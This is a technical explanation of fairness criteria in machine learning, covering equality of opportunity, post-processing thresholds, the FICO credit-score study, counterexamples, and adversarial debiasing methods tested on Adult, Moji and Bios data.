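Among the people in one group for whom R* is 0.7, a rule that satisfies equality of opportunity may use their features to accept some and refuse others. But R* already includes everything that the features reveal about repayment, so 70% of both the accepted and the refused people will repay. The bank could replace this selection with a lottery that accepts the same share, and neither the error rates nor the profit would change. Doing this at every value of R* in every group turns any such rule into a derived predictor, which uses only R* and A. The argument works for any criterion that depends only on the joint frequencies of decision, group and true label, including equalized odds and demographic parity.

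Real scores are not ideal, so the authors also bounded the cost of using an approximation. Let Y* be the best possible rule under equality of opportunity and Ỹ the best rule derived from the actual score R. For a bounded loss ℓ,

$$E\,\ell(\tilde Y,Y)\;\le\;E\,\ell(Y^*,Y)+2\sqrt2\;d_K(R,R^*)$$

The distance $d_K$ is the largest difference between R and R* in true positive rate or false positive rate, comparing the two scores within each group at every threshold. If $d_K$ is one percentage point and the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the corrected rule makes at most 2.8 percentage points more mistakes than the best possible one. The same bound holds for equalized odds.

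Nobody can compute this distance in practice, because R* is unknown. A model comes close to R* only if it is flexible enough to represent R*, has enough data from every group, and is trained on a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. When these conditions hold, changing the training can improve very little on group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, report results on large census datasets that fit this prediction.

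### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on US credit scores from 2003, taken from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). They call them FICO scores, but according to the textbook chapter *Classification*, the Federal Reserve used TransUnion's TransRisk score, which is based on FICO scores. The chapter lists 174,047 people with both a score and a recorded outcome: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian.

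The published data contain no individual records. They give each group's size, its distribution of scores, and the share of its members at each score who did not default, which is enough to draw the ROC curves and set thresholds. Hardt and colleagues assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, which gives the break-even point of 82%.

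The most profitable policy uses a separate threshold for each race, set at the score where 82% of that group's members do not default. The profit shares given earlier are fractions of what this policy earns. A lender would therefore give up less than 1% of the maximum profit by using a single threshold (99.3%) and about 7% by using equality of opportunity (92.8%), which equalizes true positive rates.

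These percentages depend on the assumed costs. *Classification* repeats the exercise assuming that a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, and leaves out the profit figures because the choice of costs is arbitrary. Under the most profitable thresholds at those costs, the true positive rate for Asian people is twice that for Black people, whereas equality of opportunity requires the rates to be equal.

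The chapter's other caveat is that nobody could retrain the score. The study compares ways of setting thresholds on one fixed score per person, so it may overstate what fairness costs a lender who could build a new score with the criterion in mind. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since there is no evidence that a commercial score comes close to R*.

### Counterexamples

A year later, Srebro co-wrote a paper on how much accuracy a correction can lose when the theorem's conditions fail. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which an accurate and fair rule exists, but correcting the most accurate model gives results no better than a coin flip.

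Their case has a single yes-or-no feature X, which could stand for a good payment record. Half of all applicants repay. Both X and A are strongly related to repayment, and A slightly more so. In one version, A matches the true label for 90% of people and X for 80%, independently of each other once the true label is known. Among 1,000 applicants, this gives:

| Group | Payment record | Applicants | Would repay | Ideal score R* |
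|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | Good (X = 1) | 370 | 360 | 0.97 |
| A = 1 | Bad (X = 0) | 130 | 90 | 0.69 |
| A = 0 | Good (X = 1) | 130 | 40 | 0.31 |
| A = 0 | Bad (X = 0) | 370 | 10 | 0.03 |

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the most accurate rule is to accept everyone with A = 1 and refuse everyone else. It is wrong for 100 people out of 1,000, and its true positive rates are 100% and 0%. A derived predictor that starts from these decisions has no information about an applicant except the group. To equalize the true positive rates, it has to accept applicants at random with the same probability in both groups, and it is then wrong half the time. Lending to everyone with a good payment record would be wrong only 20% of the time, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. Woodworth and colleagues state the result for equalized odds, but it also holds for equality of opportunity,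 because accepting people at random within a group makes the true and false positive rates equal.

The correction fails here because the yes-or-no decisions have lost the information in X. A bank that kept the ideal scores could set a threshold of 0.8 for A = 1 and 0.2 for A = 0. It would then accept exactly the people with good payment records, consistent with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. This solution depends on a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues show that under the hinge loss, which is common in support vector machines, the best model still reproduces A and ignores X, just as it does when the loss counts mistakes.

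Keeping a score is not always enough either. In a second example, the authors train on squared error, which does reward accurate probabilities, but allow the model only one feature. The trained model uses A, the better predictor, and so gives everyone in a group the same score. With the numbers above, its mean squared error is 0.09. After correction it can only give every applicant a score of 0.5, and the error rises to 0.25. A model restricted to X would have been fair from the start, with an error of 0.16. The same can happen when the model can use both features but the total size of its weights is tightly limited. Such limits are common because they keep a model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset.

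Both examples are artificial. Deleting A before training would fix the problem in each, since X carries no information about the group once the true label is known. Real features seldom have this property, so a restricted model could rely on a proxy for A in the same way, and deleting A would not help.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training, but they also keep the correction afterward. They split the records into two halves. On the first half, they search for the most accurate model whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by no more than a small tolerance. On the second, they remove the remaining gap with a correction like that of Hardt and colleagues. Removing a gap of at most α in both rates adds at most α to the error rate, so removing a gap of three percentage points lowers accuracy by at most three points.

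The second step is useful because a flexible model can meet the constraint on its training records by accident and still violate it on new people. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the gap left by the first step alone can grow with the richness of the family of models. After the second step, their bound on the gap depends on the number of records in the rarest combination of group and true label, rather than on the family's richness. Quadrupling that number halves the bound.

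Nobody knows an efficient way to carry out the first step for most interesting families of models. Even for linear models, and even when only the final decisions must be fair, the authors proved that getting close to the best solution takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. They therefore proposed a weaker condition, which constrains only the correlations between score, group and true label. For linear models trained on squared error, the best model under this condition is a simple adjustment of the best unconstrained one, so correcting the model after training works as well as imposing the condition during training.

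### Thresholds that need the group

Even with an ideal score, the bank has to know every applicant's group when it makes the decision, because each group has its own threshold. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), who developed an equivalent criterion at the same time as Hardt and colleagues, point out in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that the method therefore can't be used where privacy keeps the attribute hidden or the law forbids its use. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists the same requirement among the limitations that greatly reduce the practical value of corrections made after training.

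In the United States, for example, a lender generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a guide from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. Exceptions include collecting data to monitor compliance with fair-lending law. A lender may therefore have A for some past borrowers and still be unable to use it for the next applicant.

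Without A, the bank must treat applicants with the same score the same way. It can move its single threshold, but the score determines the TPR gap at each threshold, and the gap may not close at any useful one. To equalize the true positive rates, the bank has to change the score. It can do that during training, when it needs A only for the training records.

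## How does an adversary shown only positive examples turn the criterion into a training objective?

A year before Hardt and colleagues published their criterion, Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained a classifier against an adversary to make its decisions fairer. Their adversary receives everyone's records, whatever the true label, so the method aims at demographic parity.

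The adversary takes the representation H as input. Besides the encoder, the predictor and the adversary, the system has a decoder that is trained to reconstruct X from H, which keeps H useful for tasks not yet specified. Training lowers a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the reconstruction error while raising the adversary's loss.

Unequal acceptance rates reveal information about the group, so making the group hard to predict from H also limits unfair decisions. Edwards and Storkey prove that if even the best adversary cannot predict the group from H, no decision rule of the same complexity can accept the groups at very different rates.

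The encoder and the adversary have to stay well matched during training. Edwards and Storkey warn that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak gradients, and one that is too poor gives it uninformative ones. They tried pausing the adversary whenever its accuracy rose above a limit such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. On the Adult data and a set of hospital records, their method gave significantly better combinations of accuracy and parity than an earlier clustering method over most of the range they examined.

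### What demographic parity costs

Even a perfectly trained system of this kind has a minimum error when base rates differ. Suppose 50 of 100 people in a group would repay and the bank lends to 40. At least ten of its decisions must be wrong. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate p and its acceptance rate q. Under demographic parity q is the same in both groups, so

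$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;|p_0-q|+|q-p_1|\;\ge\;|p_0-p_1|$$

Zhao and Gordon proved this bound for every encoder and predictor in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). In the Adult test records that Zhang and colleagues used, 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women are high earners. Under demographic parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add to at least 19.1 percentage points, so one of them must be at least 9.5%. If the acceptance rates may differ slightly, the bound falls by that difference.

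Current models on Adult make too many errors for the bound to constrain them. The ordinary model of Zhang and colleagues is wrong about 17.4% of men and 7.1% of women, and these error rates already add up to 24.5 points. The bound matters more as prediction improves, because it rules out models with near-zero error in both groups.

Zhao and Gordon also measured what an adversary that receives all records costs in practice. They trained a network with three hidden layers on Adult and gave the adversary the last of these as its input. In percentage points, the results were:

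| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

Most of the gap disappeared while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4.

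Demographic parity does not close the TPR gap either. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) proves that equal acceptance rates do not determine even the direction of that gap. The bank that chose carefully in one group and at random in the other accepted 40% of each group, so an adversary that received everyone's decisions would learn nothing about group membership from them, even though the TPR gap was 40 points.

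### Training the adversary only on Y = 1

Beutel and colleagues kept the structure of Edwards and Storkey, without the decoder, and changed the adversary's data. For equality of opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with the favourable label. Their objective amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; L_Y(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\,E\big[\ell(a_\phi(H),A)\,\big|\,Y=1\big]$$

Here θ contains the weights of both the encoder and the predictor, $a_\phi(H)$ is the adversary's estimate of the probability that A = 1, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The predictor's loss $L_Y$ still includes both repayers and defaulters, because the model has to learn to tell them apart.

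The bank needs to know A only for a sample of past borrowers who repaid. After training, it discards the adversary, and the model scores new applicants from X alone.

Beutel and colleagues train both sides at once using gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) invented in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another kind, so they trained its encoder to hide which kind a picture was.

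A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. When the network computes its outputs, the layer passes H on unchanged. When the gradients travel back from the adversary's loss, the layer multiplies them by −λ before they reach the encoder. The adversary's own weights therefore move to lower its loss, and the encoder's weights move to raise it. Standard software can then minimize the plain sum of the two losses, with no alternation between networks. One training step looks like this, with step size μ:

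```
B = random batch of records (x, y)              # everyone
S = random batch of records (x, a) with y = 1   # positives only

L_Y = mean cross-entropy of predictor(encoder(x)) against y, over B
L_A = mean cross-entropy of adversary(encoder(x)) against a, over S

compute all gradients, then update:
  predictor weights -= μ * gradient of L_Y
  adversary weights -= μ * gradient of L_A
  encoder weights   -= μ * (gradient of L_Y - λ * gradient of L_A)
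```

Deleting the condition "with y = 1" turns the method back into one for demographic parity. The weight λ appears only in the encoder's update, so a small λ does not slow the adversary's learning.

### Why a defeated adversary means equal true positive rates

Let V stand for the adversary's input, which may be the decision Ŷ, the score R or the representation H. Among people with Y = 1 and V = v, let π(v) be the true share with A = 1. If the adversary answers with probability a, its average cross-entropy for these people is

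$$-\pi(v)\log a-(1-\pi(v))\log(1-a)$$

This is smallest at a = π(v), so the best possible adversary reports the true share for every v. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, derive the same result for an adversary that receives all records. The adversary's average loss is then the conditional entropy of A, the uncertainty about the group that remains once V is known:

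$$\min_\phi L_A=\mathrm{Ent}(A\mid V,Y=1)\;\le\;\mathrm{Ent}(A\mid Y=1)$$

(Here H denotes the representation, not entropy.) The right-hand side is the loss of an adversary that uses only the groups' shares among positives. The two sides are equal exactly when V and A are independent among people with Y = 1. Zhang and colleagues use this argument for demographic parity and equalized odds, and restricting the population to Y = 1 adapts it to equality of opportunity.

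The difference between the two sides is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Y = 1), which measures how much V reveals about the group among positives. Against the best possible adversary, the encoder and the predictor therefore minimize

$$L_Y+\lambda\,I(A;V\mid Y=1)$$

apart from a constant. The weight λ is the price, in prediction loss, of each unit of information about the group.

The model computes R from H and Ŷ from R, so if H is independent of A among positives, R and Ŷ are too. The true positive rates then match at every threshold and for any other decision rule built on H.

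The reverse does not hold. In the earlier example of two groups of reliable borrowers with the same mean score, the TPR gap at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but an adversary that receives the score can identify the group every time. Training would push the model to change scores that already satisfy the criterion at the bank's threshold. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the group inside the representation appears to be a stronger requirement than Hardt and colleagues' criterion and may reduce accuracy, although they got better trade-offs by tuning λ carefully.

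The derivation also assumes the best possible adversary. A real adversary has a higher loss, which makes V seem to reveal less than it does. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) identifies this gap as a possible source of error in adversarial methods and suggests that training the adversary for longer would help.

### How strong is the training signal?

Suppose the two groups contain equally many positives, with true positive rates of 80% and 60%, and the adversary receives only the decision. Its best guess is "first group" for everyone accepted and "second group" for everyone refused. That guess is right for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 60% overall, against 50% for a coin flip. The improvement in cross-entropy is much smaller:

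| Decision | Share of all positives | First group's share among these | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70% | 57% | 0.985 bits |
| Refused | 30% | 33% | 0.918 bits |
| Average | | | 0.965 bits |

Without the decision, the uncertainty would be exactly 1 bit. A TPR gap of 20 points therefore reduces the uncertainty by only 0.035 bits, or 0.024 nats, the unit most software uses.

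The saving also shrinks faster than the gap. For two groups with equally many positives, a mean true positive rate m and a small gap δ, it is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{\delta^2}{8\,m(1-m)}\ \text{nats}$$

At one tenth of the gap, the penalty is therefore one hundredth as large. Near equality, it gives the encoder almost no incentive to narrow the gap further, while the predictor may still benefit from a gap. Suppose that each percentage point by which the gap narrows raises the prediction loss by 0.001. With m = 0.7, the two effects balance at a gap of about 8 points when λ = 1 and a little under 1 point when λ = 10. A finite λ will generally leave some gap whenever closing it reduces accuracy.

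Unequal group sizes weaken the signal further. In the Adult test records, 85% of high earners are men. The ordinary model of Zhang and colleagues correctly identifies 63% of the high-earning men and 55% of the high-earning women. With these proportions, the adversary's best guess is "man" whether or not the model identifies the person as a high earner. Seeing the model's decision therefore doesn't improve the adversary's accuracy, and it lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.002 nats, from 0.429 to 0.427. If women and men were equally common in the adversary's data, the same decisions would lower the cross-entropy by about twice as much.

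Someone monitoring training should therefore compare the adversary's loss with Ent(A | Y = 1), here 0.43, rather than compare it with log 2 or rely on accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, applies this kind of check to an adversary that receives both labels. With λ = 1, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 nats of its chance level, which was 0.536 for one attribute with unequal groups. With λ = 0.1, the loss in one model fell to 0.666 against a chance level of 0.692, so the adversary could learn when the encoder was trained less strongly against it.

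Even a loss this close to chance does not prove that the true positive rates are equal. If each group has the same number of positives and the mean true positive rate is 70%, a loss only 0.005 nats below chance is compatible with a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap still has to be measured on separate data.

An adversary that receives R or H usually gets a stronger signal, since these contain everything the decision does and more.

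### The experiments of Beutel and colleagues

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on Adult using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. They trained each version ten times for 100,000 steps and averaged the results on 8,140 test records. After training, they set one threshold for everyone so that the overall share of people marked as high earners matched the training data. Without an adversary, accuracy was 82.3%. The gap between men and women in the share marked as high earners was 19.1 points overall, 5.9 points among actual high earners and 10.8 points among actual low earners.

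They say that 16.5% of the women in the data are high earners, but this does not fit their other figures. If 67% of the people are men, 30.6% of the men are high earners and 15% of the high earners are women, then about 11% of the women are high earners, which agrees with the published counts.

The predictor and the adversary drew their records from separate streams, so the experimenters could vary the adversary's data alone. They changed three things about it:

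- **Labels:** only high earners, only low earners, or equal numbers of both.
- **Groups:** men and women in their natural proportions, or in equal numbers.
- **Size:** 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 records, with 2,000 as the default.

As the theory predicts, training the adversary only on high earners or only on low earners did most to reduce the gap among those earners, and training it on both reduced all the gaps.

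The mixed setting, which Beutel and colleagues identify with demographic parity, corresponds to it exactly only if each group has the same mix of labels in the adversary's data as in the population. If all four combinations of sex and income are equally common in the adversary's data, and the adversary can't predict sex better than chance, then TPR + FPR is the same for men and women. This condition is neither demographic parity nor equalized odds, which may be why the mixed setting helped a little on every measure.

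With equal numbers of men and women, the adversary reduced every gap much more and results varied much less between runs, but accuracy fell further. When the adversary trains on a single label, balancing the groups does not change what it enforces, because the distribution of H within each group stays the same. But balancing strengthens the signal, as the calculation above shows, and makes the gradient less noisy, since a batch of 32 high earners in natural proportions contains about five women.

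Even 500 records, 1.5% of the training data, had a marked effect in most cases. This is encouraging for organizations that have to pay for or request information about people's groups. But at 32 records per step, training uses each of the 500 about 6,400 times, so the adversary could easily memorize individuals.

These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. Beutel and colleagues report the results as graphs, without significance tests. A test set of 8,140 people contains about 300 high-earning women, so sampling error can shift the women's true positive rate by five or six points, as much as the gap between high-earning men and women before an adversary is added. The effect of the label choice is more convincing because it appears in both directions.

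### Other ways to condition on the label

Training the adversary only on records with Y = 1 is a form of masking, since records with Y = 0 contribute nothing to its loss. This is simple, but it wastes data if the adversary shares the predictor's batches. A random batch of 32 Adult records contains about eight high earners, of whom only about one is a woman. A separate stream of positive records avoids this problem.

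Another option is to give the adversary the true label as an additional input, as Zhang and colleagues do for equalized odds, with an update rule of their own. The adversary's lowest possible loss is then a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A\mid V,Y)=P(Y{=}1)\,\mathrm{Ent}(A\mid V,Y{=}1)+P(Y{=}0)\,\mathrm{Ent}(A\mid V,Y{=}0)$$

It reaches its maximum only if V carries no information about the group within either the positives or the negatives, which is equalized odds. Equalized odds implies equality of opportunity, but the training effort goes mostly to the larger class. On Adult, only a quarter of the people are high earners, so three quarters of the weight falls on the low earners, who don't count toward equality of opportunity.

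How the adversary uses the label also matters. Suppose some number in H tends to be higher for men among high earners but higher for women among low earners. An adversary that adds up weighted inputs, with the label as one of them, has to give that number the same weight for both labels. The two patterns can then cancel, and the adversary misses information about gender that H contains.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, avoid this by using a separate adversary for each label. They prove that if the representation H has the same distribution in both groups within each label, every classifier built on H satisfies equalized odds, and the lower bound on the groups' errors falls to zero. On Adult, their two adversaries reduced violations of equalized odds more than LAFTR, which uses one adversary with a group-normalized loss. The methods differ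 in both the loss and the number of adversaries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Keeping only the adversary for Y = 1 would target equality of opportunity alone, as the method of Beutel and colleagues does.

Han and colleagues combine the two approaches. H passes through one layer shared by all classes and another specific to the person's true class, and the adversary receives the sum of their outputs. The adversary can therefore learn different clues for each class as well as clues the classes share.

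They tested this on two collections of text. Moji contains tweets in African American or Standard American English, and the model classifies each tweet as happy or sad. The training data are deliberately skewed so that 80% of the tweets in African American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. On data with this skew, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits accuracy under demographic parity to 70%. Bios contains biographies of people in 28 professions, divided into four groups by gender and economic status.

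The table gives accuracy and the root mean square of the TPR gaps over all classes, in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. For each method, Han and colleagues used validation data to choose the fairest model that lost at most 5% of accuracy.

| Adversary | Moji: accuracy | Moji: gap | Bios: accuracy | Bios: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 44.5 ± 3.0 |
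| Ordinary, without the label | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 7.1 ± 4.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 38.0 ± 2.2 |
| Larger, without the label | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 8.0 ± 3.1 | 77.9 ± 2.9 | 37.9 ± 1.3 |
| Label as an additional input | 67.9 ± 10.1 | 6.3 ± 3.9 | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 40.1 ± 2.7 |
| One adversary per class | 68.3 ± 10.3 | 4.7 ± 3.3 | 77.6 ± 3.3 | 34.5 ± 4.6 |
| Class-specific layers | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 4.8 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 36.3 ± 2.6 |

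The gaps look larger on Bios than on Moji partly because the measure sums each group's deviation from the overall rate, and Bios has four groups. Moji has two, so the sum equals the difference between their rates.

Every adversary greatly reduced the gap on Moji, but the differences between adversaries are small compared with the variation between runs. Class-specific layers left a smaller gap than the ordinary adversary, by 2.3 points on Moji and 1.7 on Bios. With five runs each, both differences are little more than one standard error. Han and colleagues call their method significantly better than one adversary per class on a measure that combines accuracy and fairness, but the separate adversaries left slightly smaller gaps on both datasets.

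The clearer advantage of class-specific layers is stability. On Moji, the ordinary adversary's accuracy varied by ten points between runs, while the class-specific version's varied by half a point. Some of this stability may come from size, because a larger adversary without the label was also fairly stable. But that larger adversary left bigger gaps than the class-specific version on both datasets, so the additional weights probably do not explain the whole result.

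Balancing the groups did not help here, unlike in the experiments on Adult. When Han and colleagues gave each group within a class equal weight in the adversary's training, the gap in the class-specific version rose from 4.8 to 9.6 points on Moji, with a standard deviation of 5.4, and from 36.3 to 37.0 on Bios. They applied these weights only when updating the adversary, not when updating the encoder against it. Beutel and colleagues balanced the data itself, so both updates used balanced records, which may explain the different outcomes.

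## How does the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell work, and what did it achieve?

Zhang and colleagues moved the adversary from a hidden layer to the model's output and changed how it affects the model's training. The method needs no separate encoder, so it works with any predictor trained by gradient descent, including logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability and has no hidden layers.

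The adversary always receives the score R. The rest of its data depends on the criterion:

- **Demographic parity:** R alone, for everyone.
- **Equalized odds:** R and the true label Y, for everyone.
- **Equality of opportunity:** R alone, but only for people with Y = 1.

Y and A can also be continuous. For example, the same design can make a predicted salary independent of age. But it protects only the output, so a hidden layer H may still reveal the group, which matters to an organisation that wants to share H.

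### The three terms of the update

Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss $L_Y$ with respect to the predictor's weights θ, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss $L_A$ with respect to the same weights. With step size η, each update of the predictor is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(g-\mathrm{proj}_h\,g-\alpha h\big),\qquad \mathrm{proj}_h\,g=\frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h}\,h$$

The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of g that points along h, so that improving the predictions does not help the adversary. The third raises the adversary's loss, with a strength set by α. Without the second term, the rule would be gradient reversal with α in place of λ.

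Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0), α = 1 and η = 0.01. Only the first weight affects the adversary. For steps this small, the change in each loss is its gradient times the change in the weights:

| Terms used | Change in the two weights | Change in prediction loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (−0.03, −0.04) | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| g − αh | (−0.02, −0.04) | −0.22 | −0.02 |
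| g − projection | (0, −0.04) | −0.16 | 0 |
| All three | (+0.01, −0.04) | −0.13 | +0.01 |

Gradient reversal, in the second row, still makes the adversary's task easier, because lowering the first weight improves the predictor more than α = 1 can offset. The full rule makes the task harder, and gradient reversal would have taken the same step with α = 4. In general, the full rule is equivalent to gradient reversal with α replaced at every step by λ = α + (g·h)/(h·h).

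The projection also changes where training stops. Gradient reversal stops where g = λh, which can leave a gap of several points between the groups. There, g lies entirely along h, so the projection removes all of g. Only −αh remains, and it keeps narrowing the gap even if α is small. This argument assumes exact gradients and the best possible adversary. In practice, h shrinks with the gap, and its direction on a small batch becomes mostly noise. The projection depends only on that direction, so it may then remove the wrong part of g.

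The projection also has the drawback of discarding the part of g that serves both aims. If g were (−3, 4), raising the first weight would both improve the predictions and increase the adversary's loss. With the projection, the prediction loss falls by 0.19 instead of 0.28, and the adversary's loss rises by 0.01 instead of 0.04.

The guarantee that a step never helps the adversary holds only for plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately. Rescaling can turn a step that hurts the adversary into one that helps it.

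### A five-parameter adversary

For yes-or-no labels and two groups, the adversary can be very small. It first sharpens the score:

$$s=\sigma\big((1+|c|)\,\sigma^{-1}(R)\big)$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a probability to log-odds and σ converts it back. If 1 + |c| is 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. A large c therefore turns s into something close to the decision at a threshold of 0.5, while keeping it smooth enough for gradients. The adversary then estimates the log-odds that A = 1 as

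$$w_1\,s+w_2\,sY+w_3\,s(1-Y)+b$$

The adversary learns only c, the three weights and b. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such an adversary is enough no matter how complex the predictor is. This is plausible for decisions, because a binary decision and a binary label have only four combinations.

But the formula cannot separate all four. When s is close to zero, the first three terms are also close to zero, so the estimate is close to b whatever the label. With a large c, the adversary can therefore separate only three groups in the Adult data: people the model marks as low earners, high earners it marks correctly, and low earners it marks as high earners.

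The model would give such an adversary no information only if it placed the same share of men as of women in each of these three categories, which implies demographic parity. Since 30.0% of the men but only 10.9% of the women in the test records are high earners, the women's true positive rate would have to be about 2.8 times the men's.

Zhang and colleagues report that their early models, before adjustments, were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, which they attribute to local minima. The adversary also had no input for Y alone, which may have contributed. This omission would not matter in the version for equality of opportunity, because everyone in the adversary's data has the same label.

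Their remedy was to set α = √t at step t and make the step size η proportional to 1/t. Between steps 100 and 10,000, the step size falls by a factor of 100, but the product αη, which governs the push against the adversary, falls only by a factor of 10. Training gradually shifts from accuracy to fairness, while both kinds of step still shrink towards zero. They say this made it much easier for the predictor to deceive the adversary. They also describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and say that it diverges quickly with poor settings.

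### What the propositions prove

Proposition 1 concerns where training ends. It assumes that $L_A$ is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights φ and concave in the predictor's weights θ. It also assumes that:

1. With some weights θ₀, the predictor gives everyone the same output.
2. With some weights φ₀, the adversary's loss does not depend on the predictor and equals the lowest loss any adversary could reach against θ₀.
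3. Training converges to weights θ* and φ*.

The conclusion is that the final adversary gains nothing from the predictor's output. The proof is a chain that ends where it began:

$$L_A(\theta^*,\phi_0)\ge L_A(\theta^*,\phi^*)\ge L_A(\theta_0,\phi^*)\ge L_A(\theta_0,\phi_0)=L_A(\theta^*,\phi_0)$$

The first inequality holds because the adversary has reached its minimum, and the second because the predictor has reached a maximum of the adversary's loss. The third holds because φ₀ is the best response to θ₀. The final equality holds because the predictor does not affect the loss at φ₀. All the quantities are therefore equal.

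Concavity in θ is a very strong assumption. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so unless it is constant, it decreases without bound in some direction. The adversary's loss is a cross-entropy, which is never negative. If this loss is concave over all possible values of the predictor's weights θ, it must therefore be constant in θ, and changing the predictor has no effect on it. The proposition is nontrivial only if the weights stay within a bounded region.

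Even there, the concavity assumption fails in the simplest case, where the predictor is a logistic regression and the adversary multiplies its log-odds by a number and adds a constant. For a fixed adversary, the adversary's loss is convex in the predictor's parameters θ, so it is lowest at any point where its gradient vanishes, whereas the proof needs it to be highest there. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions, and argue that no proof would work without some assumption of concavity.

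The second assumption fails for the small adversary in its equalized-odds form. The adversary is unaffected by the predictor only if all three of its weights are zero, and its loss on the Adult test records is then at least 0.636. If the predictor's output were constant, the adversary could use the labels to reach a loss of 0.611.

Propositions 2 and 3 apply the previous section's entropy argument to a predictor that wins, meaning that the best possible adversary does no better with R than without it. The model then satisfies demographic parity if the adversary receives only R, and equalized odds if it also receives Y.

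These results hold only if the adversary can use all the information in its input. A linear adversary trained on squared error, for example, guarantees only that no linear relationship remains. In Proposition 3, the benchmark is the lowest loss possible with Y alone, which is 0.611 on the Adult test records. If the small adversary receives only the ordinary model's decisions, its lowest possible loss is 0.613, so it fails to beat the benchmark even though that model's true positive rates differ by 8 percentage points between women and men and its false positive rates by 7.

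### Two small demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. The protected attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden quantity is higher on average when A = 1. The true label and a feature u both depend on this quantity, with noise added. A logistic regression that receives A and u gives each a weight of 0.7. With an adversary for demographic parity, the log-odds become 0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6. Since u is higher by one on average when A = 1, subtracting A cancels the average difference exactly. Removing A from the inputs would have left the difference in place, so the model has to use A to achieve demographic parity in this example.

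The second demonstration has a continuous output and a continuous protected attribute. The model completes analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to what?" using word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. The adversary is trained to predict how far the correct answer lies along a "gender direction". For "he is to she as doctor is to what?", the model's top answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" without the adversary, and "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" with it. The paper gives only this example and does not report the model's accuracy on the analogies.

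### The result on Adult

The main experiment trained a logistic regression on the Adult records to satisfy equalized odds for women and men. The published confusion matrices give these rates on the 16,281 test records:

| | Women, ordinary model | Women, with adversary | Men, ordinary model | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners recognized | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
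| TPR | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Low earners marked as high earners | 120 of 4,831 | 313 of 4,831 | 697 of 7,604 | 533 of 7,604 |
| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in true positive rates fell from 8.2 to 1.1 points, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 to 0.5 points. By these measures, the method came close to equalized odds with a modest loss of accuracy.

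Almost all of the reduction in the TPR gap came from the model recognizing fewer high-earning men. Their TPR fell by 6.8 points, while the women's rose by 0.3. As a result, 222 fewer high-earning men and two more high-earning women received the favourable decision. Equality of opportunity permits this, although some critics object to making one group worse off without helping the other.

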